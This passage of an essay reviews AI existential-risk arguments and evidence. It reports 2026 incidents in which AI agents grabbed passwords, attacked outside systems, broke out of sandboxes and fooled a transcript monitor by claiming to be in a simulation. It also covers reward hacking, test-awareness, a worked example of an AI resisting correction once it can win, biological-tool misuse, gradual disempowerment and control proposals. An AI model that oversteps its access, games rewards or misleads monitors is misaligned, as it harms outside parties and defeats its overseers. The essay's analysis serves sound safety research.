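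In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on those statements. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

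These findings support part of the argument for existential risk. Nobody rewarded the models for obtaining other people's passwords, but they tried to get them because access was useful for the task. They also kept going for between 10 and 34 hours per run. This is instrumental behaviour in real systems, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on any theorem about optimal agents.

The same findings count against applying the whole argument to these models. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Some of them tried to abandon the task, which an agent seeking power for later use would have had little reason to do. In the case that Anthropic studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it tried and failed to end its exercise.

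Anthropic thinks that properly isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what works. But the incidents happened because an organisation that meant to withhold access failed to do so, and Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that models would behave this badly.

One result also weakens the hope that people can keep agents safe by reading their reasoning. Anthropic gave the full Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the monitor accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation and judged that no harm was occurring. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm. Other monitors,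 which block actions as they happen, caught the incidents reliably.

In a separate incident that summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given in September, discussed the attack alongside patterns across the industry. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of its released models attacked the simulated website. However, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers trained it to be more willing to *reward hack*, which means earning a reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Training that rewards cheating can therefore lead to behaviour far more serious than changing a test. The result also suggests that developers can reduce the danger by fixing the exercises that reward cheating.

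### METR's review of the risk

METR's researchers asked whether models like these could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had argued that they were unlikely to. Its argument rested on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that affected their behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

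Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training for good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

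The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. A model that is safe because it has good goals might stay safe as it becomes more capable, but if it is safe because it would fail at anything catastrophic, that protection weakens with every improvement. The best models were improving quickly at the time of METR's review.

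### Where the danger might begin

Researchers have suggested several thresholds at which a planner would become dangerous. None has a standard test.

*Self-awareness in planning* here means that a system represents itself accurately and uses this in its plans, whether or not it is conscious. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, the consequences of preventing people from switching it off, and whether it would use that prediction when choosing what to do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the condition that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Developers can check part of this by changing the evidence a model is given. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, the model was more willing to admit possible harm. This suggests that it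 adjusts to its audience, a weaker ability than planning around its overseers.

A system that recognises tests is also harder to test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the fixed questions and still behave badly in use, which is one reason to monitor its real work too.

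*Task length* is easier to measure. METR's time horizons now reach about a working week on its tasks. Completing a week-long programming task shows that a system is competent and persistent, but not that it cares about anything beyond the program. A system with the right access could also do damage in an hour. Task length is useful mainly as a warning that an agent could carry out a long plan if it had one.

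*The ability to automate AI research* matters because better AI could then produce still better AI with little human involvement. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that these tasks couldn't set an upper limit on its ability. It still misread some complicated instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) reported that a later model, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks that a program can check, but still thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

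This ability is difficult to measure even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the threshold is.

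*Resistance to correction* bears most directly on the argument and is the hardest to measure. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

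The nearest available figures come from tasks in which a model can make progress only by crossing a boundary. Anthropic counted how often each model tried to break out of its restricted environment:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to break out |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

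More capable models don't always behave worse. The two newest did best, which is good evidence that training can reduce such behaviour. Mythos 5.1 took no reckless actions in one set of simulated tasks. But in a different simulation, based on the incident with the malicious software, it and Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how to interpret the 30%, because the models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

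Although most of these measurements rise or fall gradually, gradual changes in ability can have sudden effects. Suppose automated researchers achieve a 10% improvement in AI, and each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, the improvements add up to 20%. If r is 0.9, they add up to 100%. If r reaches 1, the total keeps growing until something else runs out, such as computer chips. A small increase in r therefore has a much larger effect when r is already near 1.

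Resistance could also appear suddenly. For example, a system with its own goals might score 60 points if it cooperates, 100 if it resists successfully, and 0 if it resists and fails. It would do better by resisting only if its chance of success were above 60%. If that chance rose from 55% to 65%, the system would switch from full cooperation to resistance, although its ability had barely changed. Tests at 55% would show only cooperation. Nobody has shown that a current model reasons like this, and the models in the 2026 incidents showed no sign of waiting for a better moment. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

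For a system like that, a good record would be weak evidence of safety, since it would have cooperated until it could win. Evaluators would have to learn what it would do with a better chance of success, either by simulating that chance convincingly in a test or by finding the objective inside the network. Mythos 5's mistake about the internet shows one difficulty with such tests. Developers train models largely in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases the models towards concluding that they are in one.

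## Danger from systems that are not general or not agents

Some disasters may not require a system that plans across many domains and acts on its plans. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology, and compares the danger to a toddler with a gun. The article still treats loss of control as a risk of general AI. Narrower or more passive systems could do great harm, but it is less clear that any of it would be existential in Bostrom's sense.

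### Misuse of biological design tools

*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) describes biological tools as narrow but highly capable AI systems trained on biological data. Some predict what a mutation will do, and others suggest new proteins. Researchers use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but some of the same predictions could help someone make a disease more dangerous. A tool can be misused this way without having goals or knowledge of people, because the user supplies the intention.

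The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading AI biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they gave 13 the highest level of concern and found that another 15 needed individual follow-up. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives what seem to be the same results as percentages, and adds that 61.5% of the highest-concern tools are fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. Nobody can recall an open-source program once people have copied it. A wider survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

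These ratings describe what the tools could help with but don't measure how much they would help an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the research on this limited and often speculative, and concluded that the chatbots and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

The largest public experiment in a real laboratory tested chatbots instead of design tools. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to complete, without instruction, a set of tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally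 block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, which could also be due to chance. The chatbot group generally got further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences, and the researchers suspect that novices couldn't recognise bad answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

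This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not quickly turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also note that newer models built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the novices' main problems. But the researchers simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so a real attempt would be harder.

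The trial also tested only whether chatbots help novices do things that experts can already do, so it couldn't measure whether design tools increase the harm that skilled people could do. Participants in a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on were worried about both. An experienced virologist doesn't need a chatbot's help to grow cells, but might use a design tool to make something that no expert could make unaided.

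Combining the two kinds of system could make both dangers worse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a general agent could choose and operate specialised tools for a user who doesn't understand them. It cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools won't be enough, because agents may bypass them. The most worrying form of danger from narrow tools therefore also involves a general agent.

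Extinction would be much harder to cause than a terrible epidemic. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes his team's attempt to find a way for AI to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team still considered extinction plausible if someone combined several pathogens and reached the communities that isolated themselves.

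Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on after society collapsed. A human group with a design tool might manage the first three, but the group would depend on the society it was destroying. An attack that didn't kill everyone could still be existential if civilisation never recovered. Nobody knows how likely that is, and RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* notes that experts don't fully understand how much biological harm frontier AI could enable.

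### Advice that people trust too much

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The system did one narrow job and could not launch anything, but it could have contributed to a nuclear war if Petrov had believed the report.

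More accurate systems can increase this danger if people check them less carefully. Suppose an old system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a new one on one day in 100,000. Suppose also that any false alarm the officers miss starts a war:

| False alarms | Share that officers catch | Average time between mistaken wars |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 10,000 | 99% | About 2,700 years |
| One day in 100,000 | 99% | About 27,000 years |
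| One day in 100,000 | 50% | About 550 years |

The new system is ten times more accurate. But if officers come to trust it so much that they catch only half of its mistakes, a mistaken war becomes five times more likely than with the old system.

Psychologists call this excessive trust *automation bias*. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages such trust. These findings don't show how well officers would check a warning of nuclear attack, but a human check helps little if the officer can't judge the system's report.

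Widespread use of a few AI models could lead many institutions to make the same mistakes. Something similar happened before the financial crisis of 2008, when credit-rating agencies used statistical models to give top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed in value. Banks and pension funds around the world had relied on those grades, so they suffered losses at the same time.

Advice can also be dangerous when the prediction behind it is accurate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. A doctor who gave them less care because of the prediction would take away what had protected them. This is the gap between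 associations and interventions that Pearl described.

A nuclear war started by an AI system's false warning would be among the worst events in history, but Vermeer's team thinks that even firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The war would be existential if they never rebuilt. Most of the danger comes from the weapons, and the AI system makes it worse by weakening a check on their use.

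### Forecasts that cause what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to explain the self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI forecast could also start a bank run. Suppose a bank has enough cash to repay 30% of its deposits today, and an AI system that its customers trust publishes a forecast of the share they will withdraw. If the forecast is 30% or less, customers withdraw only the 5% they need for ordinary spending. If it is higher, they try to withdraw 90% before the bank runs out of cash.

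| Forecast | What customers try to withdraw | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

Forecasts of 5% and 90% withdrawals are both exactly right, but the bank survives the first and fails after the second. Retraining on the results doesn't reliably lead to the forecast that the bank survives. If a system starts by forecasting 20%, actual withdrawals are 5%, and it forecasts 5% for the next similar bank. A starting forecast of 40% is followed by a panic, so the system forecasts 90% next time and is right from then on.

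Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in 2020, which they called *performative prediction*. It writes D(f) for the data that result when somebody publishes the forecast f. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, explains two standards from that theory:

- A forecast f is *performatively stable* if no other forecast has a lower average error on D(f), the data that f itself produced.
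- A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average error when each candidate is scored on the data that it would produce.

Both accurate forecasts in the table meet both standards. Now suppose that withdrawals on a calm day are either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, while a panic always produces 90%. Forecasting 5% is still stable, but it is always off by 4 points, so its average squared error is 16. Forecasting 90% leads to a bank run and has no error, so it is now the only optimal forecast, because withdrawals are easier to predict in a panic than on a calm day.

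Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect events. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them wrong. But Perdomo also shows that predictions can match the outcomes they produce and still be the worst available by the optimality standard. One possible remedy is to score forecasts partly by whether the outcome is good, but in the bank's case this could reward any message that calms customers, true or false, just as the route planner's score rewarded inventing a flood.

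In practice the effects are usually milder. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose estimates of house prices influence what houses sell for.

A system that predicts does not necessarily learn to exploit its influence on what it predicts. Ordinary training fits the system to its data without accounting for how earlier predictions changed that data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a system behaves as though it weren't there. They tested this with systems that predicted two numbers. Predicting a value above 0.5 for one number made that prediction worse, but made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Systems trained in the ordinary way almost never used this strategy.

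The researchers then added a second layer of training, which periodically replaced the worst systems in a group with slightly altered copies of the best. Many systems now used the trick, because the second layer kept those with the best results after several steps, and these tended to be the ones whose earlier predictions had made their later task easier. None of the systems needed to plan this or represent the future. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning about thermostats, the agent would be the training process, not the system that makes the predictions.

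In a simulation of a news website, recommenders trained with the second layer became accurate faster, but they also changed their readers' interests more and drove some kinds of reader away. Moving systems between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues built the simulated readers to be easy to influence, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people.

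Societies recover from bank runs, and there is no evidence that a self-confirming forecast could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. The worst case is probably a forecast of war. If two governments each trust a prediction that the other will attack, each has a reason to strike first, and an attack by either may then seem to confirm the forecast.

### Gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of the future without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these institutions can't work without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers and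 soldiers, and even dictators need police who will obey them.

If AI systems took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator asked. A company that kept humans in charge of each decision would lose business to one that didn't, which is Gwern's economic argument applied to a whole society. Culture could also drift away from human interests if AI systems increasingly created, selected and spread ideas.

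Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 10,000, while the income that people control grows from 100 to 200. People are twice as rich, but their share of total spending has fallen from 100% to 2%. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity. But if people and AI-run companies bid for the same fixed supply of land and energy, 2% of the spending buys only about 2% of the supply. If that isn't enough to live on, the disempowerment is absolute.

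Using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful evidence about incentives, but it is only a partial test because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

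*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving when it could do four-fifths of all jobs, the people doing the rest might have more bargaining power than before. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

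The argument convincingly explains how human influence could shrink, but its case that the loss would be permanent is weaker. People who still vote, own the companies and serve in the army could decide to change direction. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making such a decision harder each year. A permanent loss is much more plausible if machines also do the policing and fighting.

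If the loss became permanent, it would be existential by Bostrom's definition, even if everyone lived comfortably. It could happen without any system seeking power. AI would have to be able to do almost everything people do, but that ability could be spread across many specialised services, as in Drexler's model.

### Catastrophe without agency

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. But a machine could supply the capability while its users supplied the planning and awareness. Suppose a government has a system that is superb at breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda, but has no aims and does not model its own position. Officials choose the targets, decide when to wait, and keep the operation secret. If they used the system to gain permanent control of the world, everyone else would lose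 as much power as if the machine had taken control itself.

Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small historical example of harm from software with no strategy of its own. The people who built and used it supplied the strategy. AI could be far more dangerous because one system might help with many kinds of operation and is easy to copy. If such systems appear before machines with dangerous aims of their own, a catastrophe caused by people using them could also come first.

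A defender of Carlsmith could correctly reply that the officials and their system together still meet all three conditions, but preventing the catastrophe would require different measures. Training the system to obey its owners wouldn't help, because these officials want it to obey. Controls on access and ordinary intelligence work might help, since the officials have to communicate with one another and can direct only a limited number of operations at once.

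Another reply is that people can stop a tool but may not be able to stop an agent. A tool does nothing further when its users stop giving it tasks, while an agent with the wrong goals might resist being switched off. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Science, 2024) similarly lists malicious use separately from an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. Other people also have chances to intervene when someone misuses a tool. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures proposed by RAND, including protecting dangerous data, restricting the materials for a weapon and preparing health services for an outbreak.

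The reply is right about slow accidents and attacks that need many steps. It is much less reassuring when the people who can stop the tool are the ones misusing it. Switching off a design tool also doesn't stop a disease that is already spreading, and cancelling a false warning doesn't recall missiles that have already been launched. In the gradual scenario, any one company could stop using AI, but it might go bankrupt if its competitors kept using it.

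A permanent tyranny is the hardest case for the reply. Past tyrants depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders, and a tyrant whose system only gave advice would still need them. Machines that patrolled, arrested people and fought on command could end that dependence. They would be agents in the everyday sense because they would act, even if they never sought power for themselves.

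## Proposals to build powerful AI that stays a tool

Karnofsky expected powerful AI to be a tool because he thought most software already was one. Companies now build agents, and many customers buy them, so powerful AI will probably stay a tool only if somebody makes sure it does. Some researchers want laws that would stop developers from combining certain abilities. Others are trying to design a system that could be extremely intelligent without having any goals.

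### Two properties out of three

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning how independently a system acts, how many kinds of task it can do, and how well it does them. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three. When he wrote, only humans had that combination. A program that bids in auctions has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo has only intelligence, which is limited to Go.

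Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more checking. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous if its abilities were limited, and a highly capable general system could answer questions if it couldn't act on its own. Aguirre would also let developers combine many limited components, much like Drexler's services, as long as people could follow what the whole system was doing.

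His definitions of "strong" are fairly specific:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or important actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if the system does many tasks that nobody trained it for and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

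He counted GPT-4 as strong only in generality. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games without being told the rules, was strong in generality and intelligence. The number of strong properties determines what a developer must do:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on the risk; possibly a safety case |
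| Two | Register with a national authority | Get a safety case approved and pass independent audits |
| Three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Guarantee a limit on major harm and include an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Any number, above certain computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A *safety case* is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. Until somebody can provide the guarantee, the fourth row amounts to a ban on systems that are strong in all three properties.

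Aguirre also wants to change who pays for harm, because that could happen faster than regulation. Developers of systems strong in all three would face *strict liability*, which makes a company responsible for harm even if it was careful. American law already treats explosives this way. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, if they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable. The threat of liability should discourage some reckless projects, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Aguirre agrees that liability isn't the right way to prevent the largest risks and sees it mainly as a start.

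Aguirre's test has become harder to apply since March 2025. Agents built on the best models now do research-level mathematics, operate computers and finish software tasks that take a person a week. By his definitions, they look strong in all three properties. They may still fall short of what he calls full AGI, which would match top experts at essentially every intellectual task. But a rule based on his definitions would now require companies to withdraw or weaken products that people already use, which he warned would be very hard.

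### Counting computation

Aguirre adds two fixed limits on computation, because autonomy and generality are matters of judgement, while anyone with access to the records can count a computer's calculations. No more than 10^27 operations (additions or multiplications) could go into any output of an AI system, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. When he proposed these limits, no model had used 10^27 operations. He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

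He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to read or write as fast as a person, so the speed limit would let it run at least 10,000 times that fast. The limit is much tighter for models that reason at length. The computing OpenAI's o3 used on a set of abstract puzzles suggests that it needed roughly as many operations a second as the limit allows to solve them at human speed.

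The limit on total operations would also restrict agents that work alone. The count for each output includes the training and any earlier outputs that led to it, back to the last time a person significantly changed the input. An agent running at full speed would therefore reach the limit of 10^27 operations within 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, unless a person made such a change.

Enforcement would rely on the chips. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre proposes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. The chips could also be roughly located by timing their replies to messages. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the sender.

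The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also counts computation, but to decide which duties apply rather than to set a limit. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Such a model has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can dispute it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and number of users.

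Developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers whose models have systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An oracle and an agent trained with the same amount of computing would start with the same presumption about systemic risk, so the law distinguishes models mainly by their breadth and ability, much more than by whether they can act.

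The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also use training computation as a sign of generality. The threshold is 10^23 operations, and the model must also be able to generate language, or make images or video from text. The second condition is necessary because computation measures how much training a model received, not how many kinds of task it can do. A model that only transcribes speech could pass the threshold.

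Regulators use computation anyway because they can estimate it before a model is finished, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. Computation is also a reasonable guide to how general a language model is, because language models train on text about almost everything. Aguirre points out that GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text and got abilities they hadn't expected. A developer can therefore build a general system without intending to, and a rule based on intended purpose would not cover it. The Act avoids this by classifying models by what they can do.

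The figures will also go out of date. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in about five years. He accepts that regulators might have to keep lowering his limits and that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure. He also counts the computation used to train a large model towards the total for any smaller model that learns from its outputs, since developers could otherwise use small models to avoid the rules.

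Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI, having little power over American companies, and not treating AGI as an unacceptable risk. These are fair objections if the aim is to stop AGI, but the Act mainly regulates what companies sell in Europe.

### Defining a tool by proof of control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, uses "tool AI" to mean AI that its developers have shown to be controllable. A developer would need a quantitative guarantee of this before releasing a system, just as makers of aircraft and medicines must show their products are safe.

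One critic argued to Tegmark that tools only look safer, since a tool might still pursue power as a means to some other goal, and people could do enormous harm with a tool they fully controlled. Tegmark replied that a system without a guarantee of control would not meet the standard. He compared dangerous but controllable tools to plastic explosives, noting that the law already limits who can use them and how. Another commenter objected that a harmless-seeming "superassistant" could write world-ending code in response to a single question. Tegmark thought reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

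The critic also complained, rightly, that this definition would confuse people, because an agent that worked alone would count as a tool if its makers could control it. If Karnofsky's tools were safe, it was because they didn't act. Tegmark instead defines tools as systems that can't escape control, so his proposal depends entirely on whether anyone can guarantee that control.

Aguirre asks for much the same thing, a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a person can always shut a system down. In 2025 such proofs were possible only for simple properties of short programs, and he expected AI to help with harder ones. That expectation looks more realistic now that AI systems write computer-checked proofs of research mathematics. But someone still has to state exactly what should be proved. It's easy to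 state that an off-switch works for a program on one computer, but much harder for a system that might talk its operator out of using the switch or that has copies running elsewhere.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a Scientist AI that would be intelligent but have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and *affordances*, meaning ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI's only action would be to give probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hold in *The Scientist AI* that a system can have any depth of understanding without having preferences about what happens. Unlike Aguirre's limits, this design does not restrict how general or intelligent the system becomes.

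It would work roughly as follows:

1. Software sorts the training data into facts, such as measurements and proofs, and records of what people have said.
2. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short.
3. An *inference machine* answers a question by averaging the predictions of the theories according to their weights.
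4. A safety check estimates whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

The sorting is meant to stop the system from imitating people. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an ordinary language model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would store the fact that somebody wrote it but leave open whether the claim is true. It could likewise learn why people lie without learning to lie.

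The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but the second is one bit longer and so gets half the weight of the first, making the weights 2/3 and 1/3. If the shorter theory gives an action a 1% chance of causing serious harm and the longer one gives it 40%, the average is 14%. A system that used only its favourite theory would estimate the risk at 1%.

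*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design. A *Predictor* estimates how likely a statement is to be true. An *Explainer* can help by suggesting other statements that are relevant to the answer, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. People can then inspect the reasoning as well as the final estimate.

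*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the system, illustrates the safety check with an example. A user enters the claim that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives it a 55% chance of being true. Before the user sees this number, the Predictor also estimates the chance that releasing it will lead to harm, and the chance of the same harm if the software withholds it. If these are 30% and 1%, releasing the number would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the software withholds it.

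### Whether the predictor could still develop goals

A forecast can be accurate because it caused what it predicted, as with the bank run. To remove any incentive to exploit this, Bengio and colleagues require that training not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Training scores the Predictor only on a fixed dataset. Developers can't reward it for bringing about future events, or even pick the version that proved most accurate after release, since that version might have made the world easier to predict. The second layer of training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments had this kind of effect. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers if asked.

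This takes away one reason for the system to develop goals, but training might still produce them by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on that probability:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

- A Predictor is dangerous if releasing it, with the safety check in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit.
- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, if one picked Predictors at random in the way that training picks its starting point.
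- C is the most that training could multiply this share.

They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would require many false assurances of safety that all fit together. Suppose a plot needs 20, and a random Predictor makes each one independently with a probability of one in ten. R is then 10^(−20). Even if training multiplied R by 1,000, the risk would be only 10^(−17).

The result is very different if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose that one hidden rule, such as "underestimate any harm that helps this goal", produces all 20, and that one Predictor in 1,000 contains the rule. Then R is 1/1,000 and C × R is 1, so the theorem rules nothing out. How rare such a rule is depends on how long a description it needs. Bengio and colleagues made a related point in 2025 about theories with hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset,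 and they expected an elaborate agenda to need many more. A detailed plot plausibly needs that many, but a short general rule that works out the details when it runs may not. Hubinger and colleagues thought training might favour programs of that kind.

The 2026 paper answers that a hidden planner would still have to make a coordinated set of wrong predictions, which training would penalise with no compensating reward. That is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals in a system trained this way than in one trained by reinforcement learning. But nobody has measured C or R for a large network, so the theorem doesn't yet give a probability for any real system.

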